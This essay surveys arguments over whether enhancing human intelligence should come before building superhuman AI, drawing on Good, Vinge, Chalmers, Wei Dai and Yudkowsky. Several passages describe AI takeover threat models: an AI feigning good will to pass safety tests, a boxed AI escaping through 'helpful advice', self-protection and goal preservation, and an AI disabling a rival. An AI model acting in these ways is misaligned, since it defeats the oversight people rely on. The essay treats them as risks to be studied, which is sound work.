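# Gradual enhancement of human intelligence as a route to a safe Singularity

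## What enhancement and the Singularity mean

Gradual enhancement of human intelligence is a proposed way of reaching the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than today's humans begin to drive events. Its supporters want to use technology to make people smarter in small steps, so that the first minds to exceed the present human range belong to people with human values. They fear that a superhuman artificial intelligence (AI), if it comes first, may have quite different aims and the power to carry them out. Critics answer that enhancement is a side issue because AI will arrive long before enhancement can matter, and humanity will have to face AI's dangers anyway.

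### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make.

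I. J. Good hoped for an ultraintelligent machine and thought human survival depended on building it early. But he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations of the passage leave this condition out. Much of the worry about AI since then has been about whether anyone can meet it.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) laid out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. The first AI that is more intelligent than any human exceeds its designer by some margin. If each system in the line can build a successor that exceeds it by at least that margin, enough repetitions lead to superintelligence, unless a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention breaks the chain. Chalmers puts superintelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

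The argument for an intelligence explosion depends heavily on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability grows a hundredfold in about 49 generations. If the gains instead shrink to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, and there is no explosion. Chalmers thinks the thesis is perhaps the most promising place to resist the argument.

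The loop does not require a machine. Chalmers notes that enhanced people might find further ways to enhance people, though he expects the speed and structure of the brain to set limits. He suspects that enhancement with a biological core would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion". The loop would also be slow if it depended on births, since each generation must grow up before it can contribute to the next step.

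### The Singularity

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "Singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), using it to mean "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. In his view, minds that ran such trials much faster still would surpass humans as much as humans surpassed animals, and people living before that change could say little about what would follow.

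Vinge listed four ways the Singularity might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Or biology might improve the human intellect directly. Three of the four involve human minds, so Vinge's definition of the Singularity was never limited to AI. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has four years left. He also quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century.

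Writers use "Singularity" in at least three senses, which Chalmers distinguishes. In the loose sense, it refers to any technological change so rapid that its consequences are unpredictable. In a very strict sense, it means speed and intelligence going to infinity in a finite time, which the known laws of physics seem to forbid. Chalmers himself uses it to mean Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge uses it to mean the arrival of greater-than-human minds that drive events. His sense is useful for the dispute over enhancement because it leaves open what kind of mind comes first and how fast change happens afterwards.

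### Why a superintelligence could be a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction from a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, quotes his definition and explains why such an intellect might be lethal without malice.

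The first problem is that it is hard to specify what people want. A superintelligence told to maximise human happiness might find it easier to rewire human brains, so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars, than to build a world that anyone would choose to live in. Gathering resources, protecting itself, improving itself and keeping its original goal intact would also help it achieve almost any final goal. Humans depend on some of the same resources, so Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist, treats indifference to human survival as enough for a catastrophe.

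It may not be possible to correct the mistake afterwards. MIRI points out that a weak AI could serve its own ends best by feigning good will until it is strong, which would defeat safety tests. The change from weak to strong might also be abrupt. Yampolskiy lists three ways this could happen: a discovery that lets AI run on far less hardware, AI that designs ever faster hardware, and AI that can rapidly improve its own software. Vinge also doubted that confining the AI would keep people safe. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also let the prisoner escape.

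Alignment means getting an AI to pursue aims that its makers and humanity would endorse. Older texts call an aligned superintelligence Friendly AI. MIRI sees no reason to expect a superintelligent machine to have humanlike motives unless it is a brain emulation, which is a detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer. Supporters of enhancement rely on the similar idea that a mind that starts out human starts with human motives, though it may not keep them.

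### Enhancement and its three grades

Enhancement means any lasting increase in human intelligence by technical means. It is also called augmentation, intelligence amplification (IA) or human intelligence amplification (HIA). Vinge used IA broadly and counted a scientist with a good computer as an early case. The present debate is mostly about changes to the person through genes, drugs or brain implants. Gradual enhancement proceeds in small steps, with time to test and absorb each one before the next, rather than in a single leap far beyond the human range.

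The most prolific recent writer on enhancement is TsviBT, the pen name of a researcher who spent about a decade on alignment before turning to the subject. TsviBT supports enhancement but, in *New cause area* (2026), avoids the word when writing about reproductive technology, because it presumes an agreed idea of what is better and so leans towards eugenics. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT takes intelligence to be the ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck. This includes mathematics, engineering, judgement, creativity and political charisma, but not kindness, conscientiousness or emotional stability, so raising someone's intelligence in this sense does not guarantee better character.

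Enhancement comes in three grades, according to where people end up:

- Raising average people within the human range. Nobody becomes smarter than the smartest people already are, but a population has more able people in it.
- Producing many more people at the present top. Minds of a kind that now appears a few times in a generation would become common.
- Going beyond anyone who has lived. There is no example to study, and only this grade produces superhuman minds.

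Much of the literature sorts methods by the size of the boost instead. The usual unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely a trait is spread, which equals 15 points on IQ scales. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* defines weak enhancement as a gain of less than 1 SD, medium enhancement as 1 to 2.5 SD, and strong enhancement as more than 2.5 SD. The final grade also depends on where the person starts. A strong boost of 45 points takes an average person to 145, which is well within the human range, but it takes someone at 160 to 205, a level that probably nobody has.

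### What the numbers mean

The table shows the share of people at or above each level, assuming intelligence follows a bell curve with a mean of 100, even at the extremes.

| Distance above the mean | IQ | Rarity | Expected number among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| +3 SD | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| +5 SD | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
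| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| +7 SD | 205 | 1 in a trillion (roughly) | none |

Each additional standard deviation of intelligence is rarer by a larger factor than the one before. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, so probably none of them reached +7 SD. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, TsviBT sets that level as the goal for many people at once.

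Because the curve is steep, a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people at the top. The *FAQ* on weak enhancement describes a case where a random tenth of the population gains half an SD. Among those people, an IQ of 160 or more becomes about seven times as common, because everyone who was at 152.5 or above now reaches 160. The number of such people in the whole population rises by a factor of about 1.6. Applying the lowest grade of enhancement widely therefore also produces some people at the level of the next grade.

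However, IQ is a poor measure at the extremes. An IQ score is a person's rank among other people, converted to a scale. An IQ of 205 corresponds to about one person in a trillion on an assumed curve, and no population has ever been large enough to calibrate a test at that level. The score also gives no direct information about what such a person could do. IQ points are not equal units of ability, either. The *FAQ* claims that a rise from 130 to 160 adds far more to a person's expected benefit to the world than a rise from 100 to 130, but marks the claim "citation needed". People can also train for IQ tests, so a higher score is weak evidence of higher general ability.

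People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Chalmers warns that this correlation may not hold in other kinds of system, and that even a good measure of intelligence might track calculation better than wisdom. His warning is mainly about machines, but it also applies to some extent to people far outside the range in which anyone has observed the correlation. TsviBT concedes that IQ is a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability, but uses it because it is measurable and, in TsviBT's judgement, good enough.

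### Three jobs for enhancement

People who recommend enhancement as protection against AI may want it to serve any of three purposes, and much of the dispute comes from confusing these purposes.

Enhanced people might replace AI. People usually want to build AI for the cures, inventions and wealth it would bring. TsviBT (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, suggests that there would be less motive to take the risk of building AI if millions of geniuses were already supplying these things. A dozen extraordinary minds would not be enough to do the work expected of AI, but a very large number of people at today's highest level of intelligence conceivably might be.

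Enhanced humans might instead keep pace with AI, so that they still understand what the machines are doing and remain comparably capable. If AI keeps improving, people must keep improving at a similar rate, which is why those who hope for this usually look to brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a computer. In one of the forecasts MIRI collected, Justin Rattner, then chief technology officer of Intel, expected human and artificial intelligence to merge by 2048 into something bigger than either.

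Enhancement might instead produce the people who make AI safe. Once these researchers had worked out how to align a superintelligence, they would not need to stay ahead of AI. A modest number might be enough, provided that they are good enough and that nobody builds a dangerous AI before they finish. TsviBT understands this to be the main hope for enhancement held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known theorist of AI risk.

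An objection can defeat one of these plans without affecting another. If no brain can ever match a data centre, enhanced humans cannot keep pace with AI indefinitely, but a brilliant person might still solve alignment beforehand. If enhancement only ever reaches a few thousand people, they cannot replace AI, but they may be enough for a research programme.

### The main views and what divides them

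*Some thoughts on singularity strategies* uses "IA first" to mean putting intelligence amplification ahead of AI. Supporters of this approach want smarter humans to exist before anyone builds a superhuman machine. Those who consider enhancement a side issue reply that superhuman AI will arrive first, and that the effort should go into making AI safe. A third camp, which now includes Yudkowsky, would halt or delay the development of more capable AI and use the time to enhance people. Advocates of brain implants hope to connect humans to machines so closely that neither leaves the other behind. Others, such as Riccardo Zucco in a comment on TsviBT's 2026 post, would build an aligned AI first and let it develop safe enhancement far faster than humans could.

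Supporters and critics of this route disagree on five questions. Can enhancement produce people well beyond today's most intelligent, or only more people at that level? Can enhanced people grow up, train and start work before AI becomes dangerous, or would AI development have to be halted to give them time? Would they be safer than an equally capable AI, given that they would start with human sympathies but also human rivalries? Would a smarter population lower the risk from AI, or would many of its most intelligent members build AI sooner? Could AI systems do the safety research that supporters want from enhanced humans, and do it sooner?

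## The case for enhancing humans before building AI

Supporters of enhancing humans before building AI argue that people as they are now are probably not clever enough to build a superintelligence safely, and that smarter people would have a better chance. They also argue that if enhancement goes wrong, the minds in charge afterwards will have started out human, so they are likely to preserve more of what people value than an unaligned machine would.

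### Vinge on intelligence amplification

In 1993 Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman minds than pure AI. People who enhance a human start with a mind that already works, because evolution has solved the hardest problems, whereas AI builders have to work out what a mind is and then construct a machine that has all of it. As a speculative precedent, Vinge cited the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's suggestion that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life, which consisted of growing crystals, and later outgrew it.

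Most of the projects he proposed were ordinary computer science. He wanted chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams, hoping this would stimulate work on such teams just as computer entrants had stimulated work on AI. He wanted decision-support software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving advice, and network tools that make a group more effective than its members. He suggested displays that would let people use their intuition to steer programs that search for the best answer through many small improvements. He also asked for computer access that did not tie people to a desk. The internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was progressing faster than anything else on his list, and he thought it might be the first to bring on the Singularity.

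His more radical proposals involved the nervous system. Even a link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. Adding a fast connection to an adult brain looked far harder, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might develop around the connection.

Much of the computer science on this list now exists, and anyone with a phone has the portable access Vinge asked for. But these tools help AI developers at least as much as anyone else, and AI has advanced much faster than any method of making people smarter. Vinge observed that enhancement starts from a working mind, which is still a reason to expect the result to be a more familiar kind of mind, though this starting point has not led to quick progress.

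Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he ended up unconvinced. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one that grew out of "fang and talon". He was sure only that these proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. Even so, the best future he could imagine was one in which humans became their own successors and their knowledge of their roots tempered any injustice.

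He did not ask anyone to slow AI down. He expected AI research and amplification to help each other, and he thought a country that banned advances in automation would only ensure that someone else got them first. His essay therefore gives reasons to work on enhancement, but not to finish it before building AI.

### Wei Dai's argument

The computer engineer Wei Dai supplied that reason in 2011, in *Some thoughts on singularity strategies*. Justin Shovelain had independently circulated a draft that argued for "IA first" along much the same lines, and Dai heard that most of its two dozen or so readers agreed or nearly agreed. Dai was surprised that so few people spoke up for building AI first. The argument has six steps:

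1. A world with no intelligence above today's human level will not last indefinitely. Over the billions of years ahead, either a superintelligence will appear or civilisation will collapse. Sooner or later, then, humanity will want a superintelligence that shares its aims, whether people build it from scratch or produce it by improving human minds.
2. There is some minimum level of intelligence below which builders have a negligible chance of making a safe superintelligence.
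3. Today's humans seem, at best, just barely smart enough to make an unsafe one.
4. It would be a surprising coincidence if the two tasks required the same level of intelligence. A safe superintelligence has to meet every requirement that an unsafe one does, and more, so its threshold cannot be the lower of the two.
5. Humans are therefore probably below the threshold for safe superintelligence. If they try to build one now, they will probably fail even with unlimited money, and they may well build an unsafe one by mistake or help someone else to do so.
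6. It is therefore better to raise human intelligence first and to try to delay all significant AI work until smarter people are ready to do it.

The third step matters most because if humans are only just above the lower threshold, they are unlikely to be above the higher one too. If humans are well above the lower threshold, they might also be above the higher one, and so already able to build a safe superintelligence. Dai offered the step as an intuition and did not try to measure either threshold.

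Dai thought cloning and embryo selection (choosing which IVF embryo to implant by its genes) were known ways to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, whose ability Dai equated with an IQ of 180 or more. On the usual bell curve, about one person in 20 million is at that level, or some 400 people alive today. The children would grow up to do research on safe AI. Dai also listed drugs and surgery for people already living, and brain emulation followed by enhancement of the emulated minds. How much enhancement is enough depends on where the higher threshold lies. Probably no one alive today has an IQ of 200, and Dai wrote that if a safe AI needed at least ten such people, there would be little point in pushing for AI first.

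### The inverted U

Dai also thought it safe to assume that the risk of accidentally building an unsafe AI first rises and then falls as the builders get smarter. Builders of low ability are harmless because they cannot make a superintelligence at all. Somewhat smarter builders can make one but cannot make it safe. The smartest can make it safe, or can at least see that they are not ready. The risk is the chance that the builders make a superintelligence multiplied by the chance that it is unsafe. Dai gave no figures, so the numbers in this table are only an illustration.

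| Ability of the builders | Chance that they make a superintelligence | Chance that it is unsafe if they do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| Middling | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| High | 95% | 20% | 19% |

The inverted U creates a problem for gradual enhancement. If people are now on the rising side, making everyone slightly smarter increases the danger, and moving in small steps keeps humanity near the peak for longer. People who are "just barely" able to build an unsafe AI could easily be on that side. Dai's plan addresses this partly by aiming for researchers far out on the falling side, rather than a small gain for everyone, and partly by delaying AI so that people don't build a superintelligence while they are at the dangerous level. Without the delay, the curve is as much a reason to avoid enhancement as to pursue it.

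Dai's second reason for preferring enhancement was that if it led to disaster, the future would be more likely to be "at least partly influenced by human values" than if AI did. An enhanced elite that seized power might be cruel, but its members would probably still care about some of the things other people care about, such as friendship or curiosity, whereas an unaligned AI might care about none of them. This advantage only applies if enhanced people end up in charge. If enhancement is too slow, an unaligned AI may arrive first.

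### Are there really two thresholds?

Several readers disputed the claim that humans are barely capable of building an unsafe superintelligence. One pointed out that people always look barely able to do a thing when it first becomes possible. Humans would then look much the same whether they were just above the threshold or far above it.

Another reader thought that humans were more than smart enough to build an unsafe AI, given enough time. People had worked out probability theory within the last 500 years, utility theory within the last 100 and a formal theory of causality within the last 50. Even at one fundamental breakthrough per century, the reader argued, five more centuries should be plenty. Dai replied that he was considering at most the next 100 years. If AI takes longer than that, enhancement or brain emulation will probably come first without any special effort, so nobody needs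 to choose between the strategies. The reader found the claim much more plausible with that limit.

A related objection was that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates. Humans invented windmills and later space shuttles without becoming a different species. Dai suggested that a somewhat less intelligent humanity might have stopped at windmills, which require only physical intuition and trial and error. Space shuttles require higher mathematics and computers, which people below a certain level of intelligence could not understand, let alone invent. The objector thought that such people would still build space shuttles if they discovered how to organise science and their civilisation survived long enough, though they would learn more slowly and each would master less.

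This objection weakens the idea of an absolute threshold, but slowness can be fatal too. Suppose today's humans need 40 years to build an unsafe superintelligence and 200 years to learn how to build a safe one. They can do both, but the unsafe one comes first. If enhancement makes all research four times faster, the times fall to 10 and 50 years, and the unsafe one still comes first. Enhancement changes the order only if it helps safety research more than it helps other AI research, or if it makes people more willing to wait.

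One critic asked Dai for evidence that researchers of von Neumann's ability, if they built a general AI, would be at least twice as likely to make it safe as researchers who were merely very intelligent. Dai did not provide any, but replied that if even these researchers could not attempt a safe AI without unacceptable risk, they would realise it, assuming they were no less rational than people today, and would look for a more indirect route. This argument relies on the good judgement of smarter people rather than on their technical skill.

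The supposed coincidence between the two thresholds is also hard to assess. In a later discussion, one participant imagined every possible combination of human intelligence and problem difficulty, and treated them all as equally likely. Experience rules out the cases in which humans are far more intelligent than a safe AI requires, and in most of the remaining cases they are not intelligent enough, so it would be lucky if human intelligence were sufficient. But the result looks quite different if one holds human intelligence fixed and considers all the lower levels at which the threshold might lie. The participant concluded that the answer depends heavily on how one frames the question.

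Another objection, close to Vinge's view of amplification, came from a commenter who argued that humans will build advanced machines with the help of slightly less advanced ones. On this view, it hardly matters that those humans have the same genes as the people who made flint axes. If the commenter is right, better tools could take humanity past either threshold without any change to the brain, though presumably they would take it past the lower one first.

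Other critics thought the plan was too slow. One wrote that if humans can already build an unsafe AI, economic, political and psychological pressures will lead someone to do it within a few decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned in 2006 that waiting for enhancement could be fatal if AI was easier. Dai answered that work on safe AI could itself bring unsafe AI sooner. A safe AI project might leak ideas and code, encourage rivals or produce an unsafe AI by accident, and people building an AI are poorly placed to campaign against AI. Dai added that a safe AI can never be easier to build than an unsafe one, whereas the difficulty of enhancement has no logical connection with either. Enhancement could therefore be quick, but the argument gives no evidence that it will be.

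### Would smarter people want to reduce the risk?

The threshold argument does not guarantee that enhanced people will work on safety. Dai thought that smarter people would find the extra difficulty of building safe AI less daunting, so they would be less tempted to save time by neglecting safety. The danger of unsafe AI would also be more obvious to them.

A later commenter replied that getting very smart people to reduce AI risk "is itself an alignment problem". They might speed up AI instead, or do nothing about the risk. One proposal was that parents already worried about AI adopt the technology early and raise their children to share the concern. Organisations working on AI risk might pay for it as an employee benefit. That would influence a few families at most, and children do not always adopt their parents' causes.

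Dai's reply is more convincing when people build dangerous AI because they misunderstand it than when they understand the danger but expect a rival to go ahead if they stop. Vinge thought this kind of competition would defeat any ban. TsviBT had always assumed that more human brainpower was good, but wrote a defence of that view in 2025 after several people asked whether enhancement would just supply more people to build unsafe AI.

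### Other versions of the case

Dai wanted a small number of exceptional researchers, while the blogger Roko (2009), in *Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation*, was more concerned with the public. Nick Bostrom had proposed enhancing research scientists because there are so many of them that even a small average gain would add a great deal of research. Roko expected an even larger benefit from society as a whole making better decisions.

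Roko imagined a gain of about 30 IQ points for everyone. On the bell curve, that would raise the number of people at 160 or above from about 250,000 to about 180 million. Roko admitted giving no support for the claim that this would be enough to save the world. The underlying idea was that it takes a lot of intelligence to notice the danger from AI, and that if few people notice it, safety will get so little money and staff that even a thousand years would not be long enough.

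Critics answered that politics and institutions decide where money goes, and that clever people are prone to groupthink. One added that people learn about problems from experience, whether or not they are clever. Roko replied that experience may come too late with AI, because the first failure could kill everyone. This is a good reason to value foresight, but politicians can still gain more from appearing to deal with a danger than from dealing with it, although better-informed voters would make that harder.

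*Smarter humans, not artificial intellegence* also focuses on average intelligence, which its author would raise through "traditional breeding and genetic manipulation". The author thinks this is more likely to reduce the risk of human extinction in the short and medium term than studying the risks of AI, and expects it to improve health and wealth too. But breeding takes generations, so it is hard to see how it could help in the short term.

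Chalmers bases the case on values rather than ability. He distinguishes AI made by extending or emulating humans from AI designed in other ways. A mind of the first kind will probably keep the basic values of the person it came from, though its circumstances may change other values. For instance, an emulation that wants to survive may value emulations more highly than biological people do. Such minds will also inherit human faults, but these are at least faults "that we understand well". Another attraction is that people living now might survive the Singularity in an enhanced form.

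Chalmers nevertheless thinks it is entirely possible that other kinds of AI will come first, and that deterring all research on them is probably unrealistic. He would perhaps encourage the human route, but without relying on it entirely. He also suggests a way to make an intelligence explosion among machines more gradual. Designers could give the first AIs a strong aversion to creating successors, study them carefully and only then decide whether to build the next generation. He calls this far from foolproof, but if it worked, AI development would have some of the caution that supporters of gradual enhancement value.

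The philosopher David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects superintelligence to grow out of human biology. He thinks changes to embryos will take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to add up, which is too slow for a Singularity. He expects the explosion to come instead from "biohackers" who edit their own genes later this century. Specialised AI would help them simulate each change before making it, and as they became smarter they would find further changes to make.

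Pearce's own example shows how hard this could be. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene that improves learning, but the cleverer mice also seemed more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the experiment might alter a second gene to dull the pain, and each correction would complicate the next. Controlled trials in humans would take decades, and Pearce expects ethics committees to reject most of them, so he predicts people will experiment on themselves without permission. His route is biological, but it is not gradual in the sense of testing and absorbing each step before the next.

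Pearce also disagrees with the others about human values. Dai and Chalmers see the human starting point as a partial safeguard, but Pearce regards unreformed human nature as the greatest threat to the future of conscious life, greater than a runaway AI. He notes that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. He would therefore change people's capacity for aggression and empathy as well as their intelligence.

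## The case that enhancement is a side issue

Critics who call enhancement a side issue claim only that it does not change whether the arrival of superhuman AI goes well. They can still welcome its other benefits, since smarter people might cure diseases and run better governments. But they conclude that anyone whose main worry is AI should put their effort into making AI safe.

Some critics call enhancement a side issue because they think it will come too late to matter. Others argue that even if it came in time, the main task of building a safe superintelligence would remain. Events could prove the first objection wrong, but the second does not depend on timing.

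Eliezer Yudkowsky made both claims in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He drafted the chapter in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. At the start of his career, he considered working on either enhancement or AI. He chose AI mainly because he did not expect enhancement beyond the human range to arrive in time to make much difference.

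### Why coming second might be useless

Yudkowsky thought that the future of life from Earth might depend mainly on whichever mind first passed some key threshold of intelligence, which he called a first-mover effect. One such threshold is the point at which self-improvement sustains itself. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in all before the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the process can go on without limit. An AI just past this threshold might become superintelligent within weeks, while its closest rival was still just short of it. In one of his examples, an AI invents nanotechnology six hours before another AI and uses the lead to shut its rival down.

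If Yudkowsky is right, people enhanced after that moment have no influence on the outcome, because a safe superintelligence would not need their help and an unsafe one would not let them intervene. If AI improves gradually instead, and many systems of similar ability keep one another in check, people enhanced later might still contribute. Yudkowsky considered sharp jumps the most likely case. So far, several companies have built systems of similar ability, and none has pulled far ahead. But he expected the jump to come once AI could drive its own improvement, so steady progress before then is only weak evidence against him.

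### How much choice people have about the order

Wei Dai's plan was to enhance people and delay AI. Yudkowsky thought people had far more control over speeding a technology up than over slowing one down. A small group with enough money can speed up research. Slowing it requires most of the people involved to cooperate, and persuading them may take decades. Stopping it usually requires everyone to cooperate, since a single defector can carry on, and he thought getting everyone to cooperate was impossible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than changing global politics.

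He also suggested asking whether success with one technology would help people deal with another. He wanted safe AI to come before nanotechnology because it would help people cope with nanotechnology's dangers, while nanotechnology would supply huge computers that made AI easier to build but no easier to make safe. He believed that AI and enhancement would each help with the other, so this test does not settle their order, and much depends on which can come first.

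To show how little choice there may be, Yudkowsky took a deliberately extreme case. Someone who is nervous about AI proposes to scan people into computers, neuron by neuron, and upgrade them slowly until they are superintelligent, all before anyone builds an AI. He saw four difficulties:

1. The computer has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information. This takes far more computing power than the brain itself has, and so more than a well-designed AI should need.
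2. The scan would probably require advanced nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer more powerful than all living human brains together.
3. Scanners this good would already have given researchers detailed pictures of working neural circuits for some years, and the researchers would have been doing their best to understand them.
4. Upgrading the copy requires an excellent understanding of what the brain's high-level functions do and how they produce intelligence. Someone with that knowledge would be well on the way to building an AI.

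By the time anybody could carry out the plan, then, somebody else would probably have built an AI.

The point about computing power is strong, because a faithful brain simulation has to include a lot of biology that an AI doesn't need. The point about nanotechnology is weaker, because Yudkowsky himself noted a suggestion that ordinary improvements in electron microscopy, or in optical methods that image tissue layer by layer, might be enough to scan a brain.

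Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to expect AI before upgraded brain emulations, but it does not show that AI must come before every kind of enhancement. He observed that parts of the same science would make smaller projects possible earlier. People might add neurons to living brains, connect brains to computers, connect brains to each other, or build an AI. The first three are forms of enhancement.

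### The bird and the 747

Yudkowsky compared the plan to turning a bird into a jumbo jet. Building a Boeing 747 from scratch is hard, but he suggested that starting from a bird would be no easier. An engineer would have to enlarge a real bird's design in stages, keeping it able to live at each one, until it was as big and as fast as a 747, and then make the same changes to a living bird without killing or hurting it.

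Scaling up the bird fails. A bird ten times as large in every dimension has a hundred times the wing area but a thousand times the weight, so each square metre of wing has to support ten times as much. Solving this problem takes knowledge of aerodynamics, and people with that knowledge can build the aeroplane. Yudkowsky added that they could then, metaphorically, have the 747 upgrade the bird. In the same way, people who understood intelligence well enough to redesign a human mind could build an AI, and the AI could help with the redesign.

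The history of flight gives some support to this comparison. Data on engines in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* suggest that the date when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight was a good guide to when aeroplanes would arrive. An imaginary sceptic in the essay argues that this date hardly matters, because evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds and engineers should not expect to manage it quickly. But once engineers had enough power, they did not have to repeat evolution's work. Flight is only one technology, though, and a brain does many more things than a wing.

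In their 2015 survey of proposed responses to AI risk, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy suggested that it might be easier to copy a brain than to understand it, just as someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design a new one that stays up. This is a fair reply about copying. But the plan also requires upgrades, and someone who has copied a house without understanding it is in no position to add ten floors.

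Selective breeding is a better counterexample. Farmers who knew no aerodynamics produced domestic turkeys much heavier than wild ones by breeding from the heaviest birds. Embryo selection is similar, because parents can choose among embryos without anyone knowing how the genes involved affect the brain. The comparison with the 747 is therefore a weak argument against this kind of enhancement. However, the heaviest turkey breeds can barely fly, which illustrates another of Yudkowsky's concerns, that a body or brain can tolerate only so much change.

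AI developers have also needed less understanding than Yudkowsky supposed. He thought that people could build a safe AI only if intelligence was no longer a mystery. Since then, the most capable systems have come from training large neural networks that their makers largely do not understand. He had warned that such networks were opaque, and that researchers might end up with powerful methods that could produce unsafe AI but not safe AI. Developers' progress without this understanding supports his prediction that AI would come first, though he had expected them to understand more by then.

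### Enhancement within the human range

Some kinds of enhancement are much easier than scanning a brain, but Yudkowsky thought they would achieve too little. Raising an average person to an IQ of 140 is very different from raising a Nobel laureate to a level beyond any human. Caffeine and piracetam, a drug that some people take to improve their memory, may make some people a little smarter, but neither will make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein. If the enhanced person is no smarter than people who already exist, humanity has gained no new ability to deal with its greatest dangers. Yudkowsky asked whether the same time and effort would be better spent finding an extremely smart person and putting them to work on the problem.

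This objection is convincing for small-scale enhancement. If IQ follows the usual bell curve, about 30 million people alive today have an IQ of 140 or more, and one more would make no noticeable difference. A talent search is also much quicker than enhancement, because an adult genius can start work straight away.

The objection is weaker if enhancement can produce many people at the very top. If IQ follows a bell curve, only about eight living people should have an IQ of 190 or more. Some of them will be small children, some will never get a decent education, and others will prefer to work on something else. A method that produced a thousand such people would not raise the upper limit of human intelligence, but it would multiply their number more than a hundredfold, which no talent search could do. Yudkowsky judged enhancement by the best mind it could create, which is the right measure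 if a single person's insight will solve alignment. But if the work needs many brilliant people to check and extend each other's results, their number matters too, and enhancement within the human range could be valuable.

### Waiting for enhanced people

Dai wanted to put off significant AI work until smarter people could do it. Yudkowsky had already rejected deliberately leaving safe AI to enhanced people, because that plan fails catastrophically if AI arrives first, which he feared would happen. Biologists would have to struggle with bad designs left by natural selection, regulators might refuse to approve experiments on humans, and even geniuses take years to learn their subject.

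The outcome of waiting depends on how hard the two technologies are, and on whether work on safe AI also speeds up unsafe AI.

| Difficulty | If nobody works on safe AI meanwhile | If some people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI is much easier than enhancement | AI arrives and nobody knows how to make it safe | There is some chance that AI is safe |
| Enhancement is much easier than AI | Enhanced people arrive in time but start from scratch | Enhanced people arrive in time and have earlier work to build on |
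| They are about equally hard, and safety work barely speeds up AI | Either may come first, and nobody is prepared for AI | Either may come first, but people are better prepared |
| They are about equally hard, and safety work speeds up AI | Enhanced people may narrowly come first | AI may narrowly come first |

Waiting has a clear advantage only in the last case. Yudkowsky thought it could help only in "a relatively small region of possibility" and would be useless or harmful in most other cases.

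Another of his reasons for starting early was that engineers cannot invent safety at the last moment and add it to a finished AI. People also seem to need at least ten years of practice to do outstanding work in any field. Mozart began composing as a small child but didn't write outstanding symphonies until he was about 17. If researchers wait until AI is close, they won't have time to become experts before they are needed.

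Early work could also help people who put their hopes in enhancement. One reader of Dai's post suggested that an organisation should plan how to use brain emulation or enhancement to build safe AI. For instance, it could develop better textbooks on the subject, so that future people would be more likely to get it right. Enhanced researchers would then start from a developed field rather than a few speculative essays.

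Yudkowsky objected to neglecting AI safety in the hope that enhanced people would take care of it, but he did not oppose enhancement itself. He said he would be "pleasantly surprised" if enhanced people built a safe AI before anyone else had the chance, but that anyone who wanted this would probably have to work hard to speed up enhancement technology. He was not strongly confident that safe AI was easier or less dangerous than enhancement. He wrote that he might switch jobs if there was a technique that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to make a difference.

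### Dai's reply

Dai's answer is, in effect, that we may live in the small region. Dai found it plausible that unsafe AI is about as hard to build as enhancement is to achieve, and that safe AI is much harder. If so, people who try to build a safe AI will probably not finish in time. They will also use up talent and money that could have gone into enhancement, and they may help other developers build an unsafe AI first.

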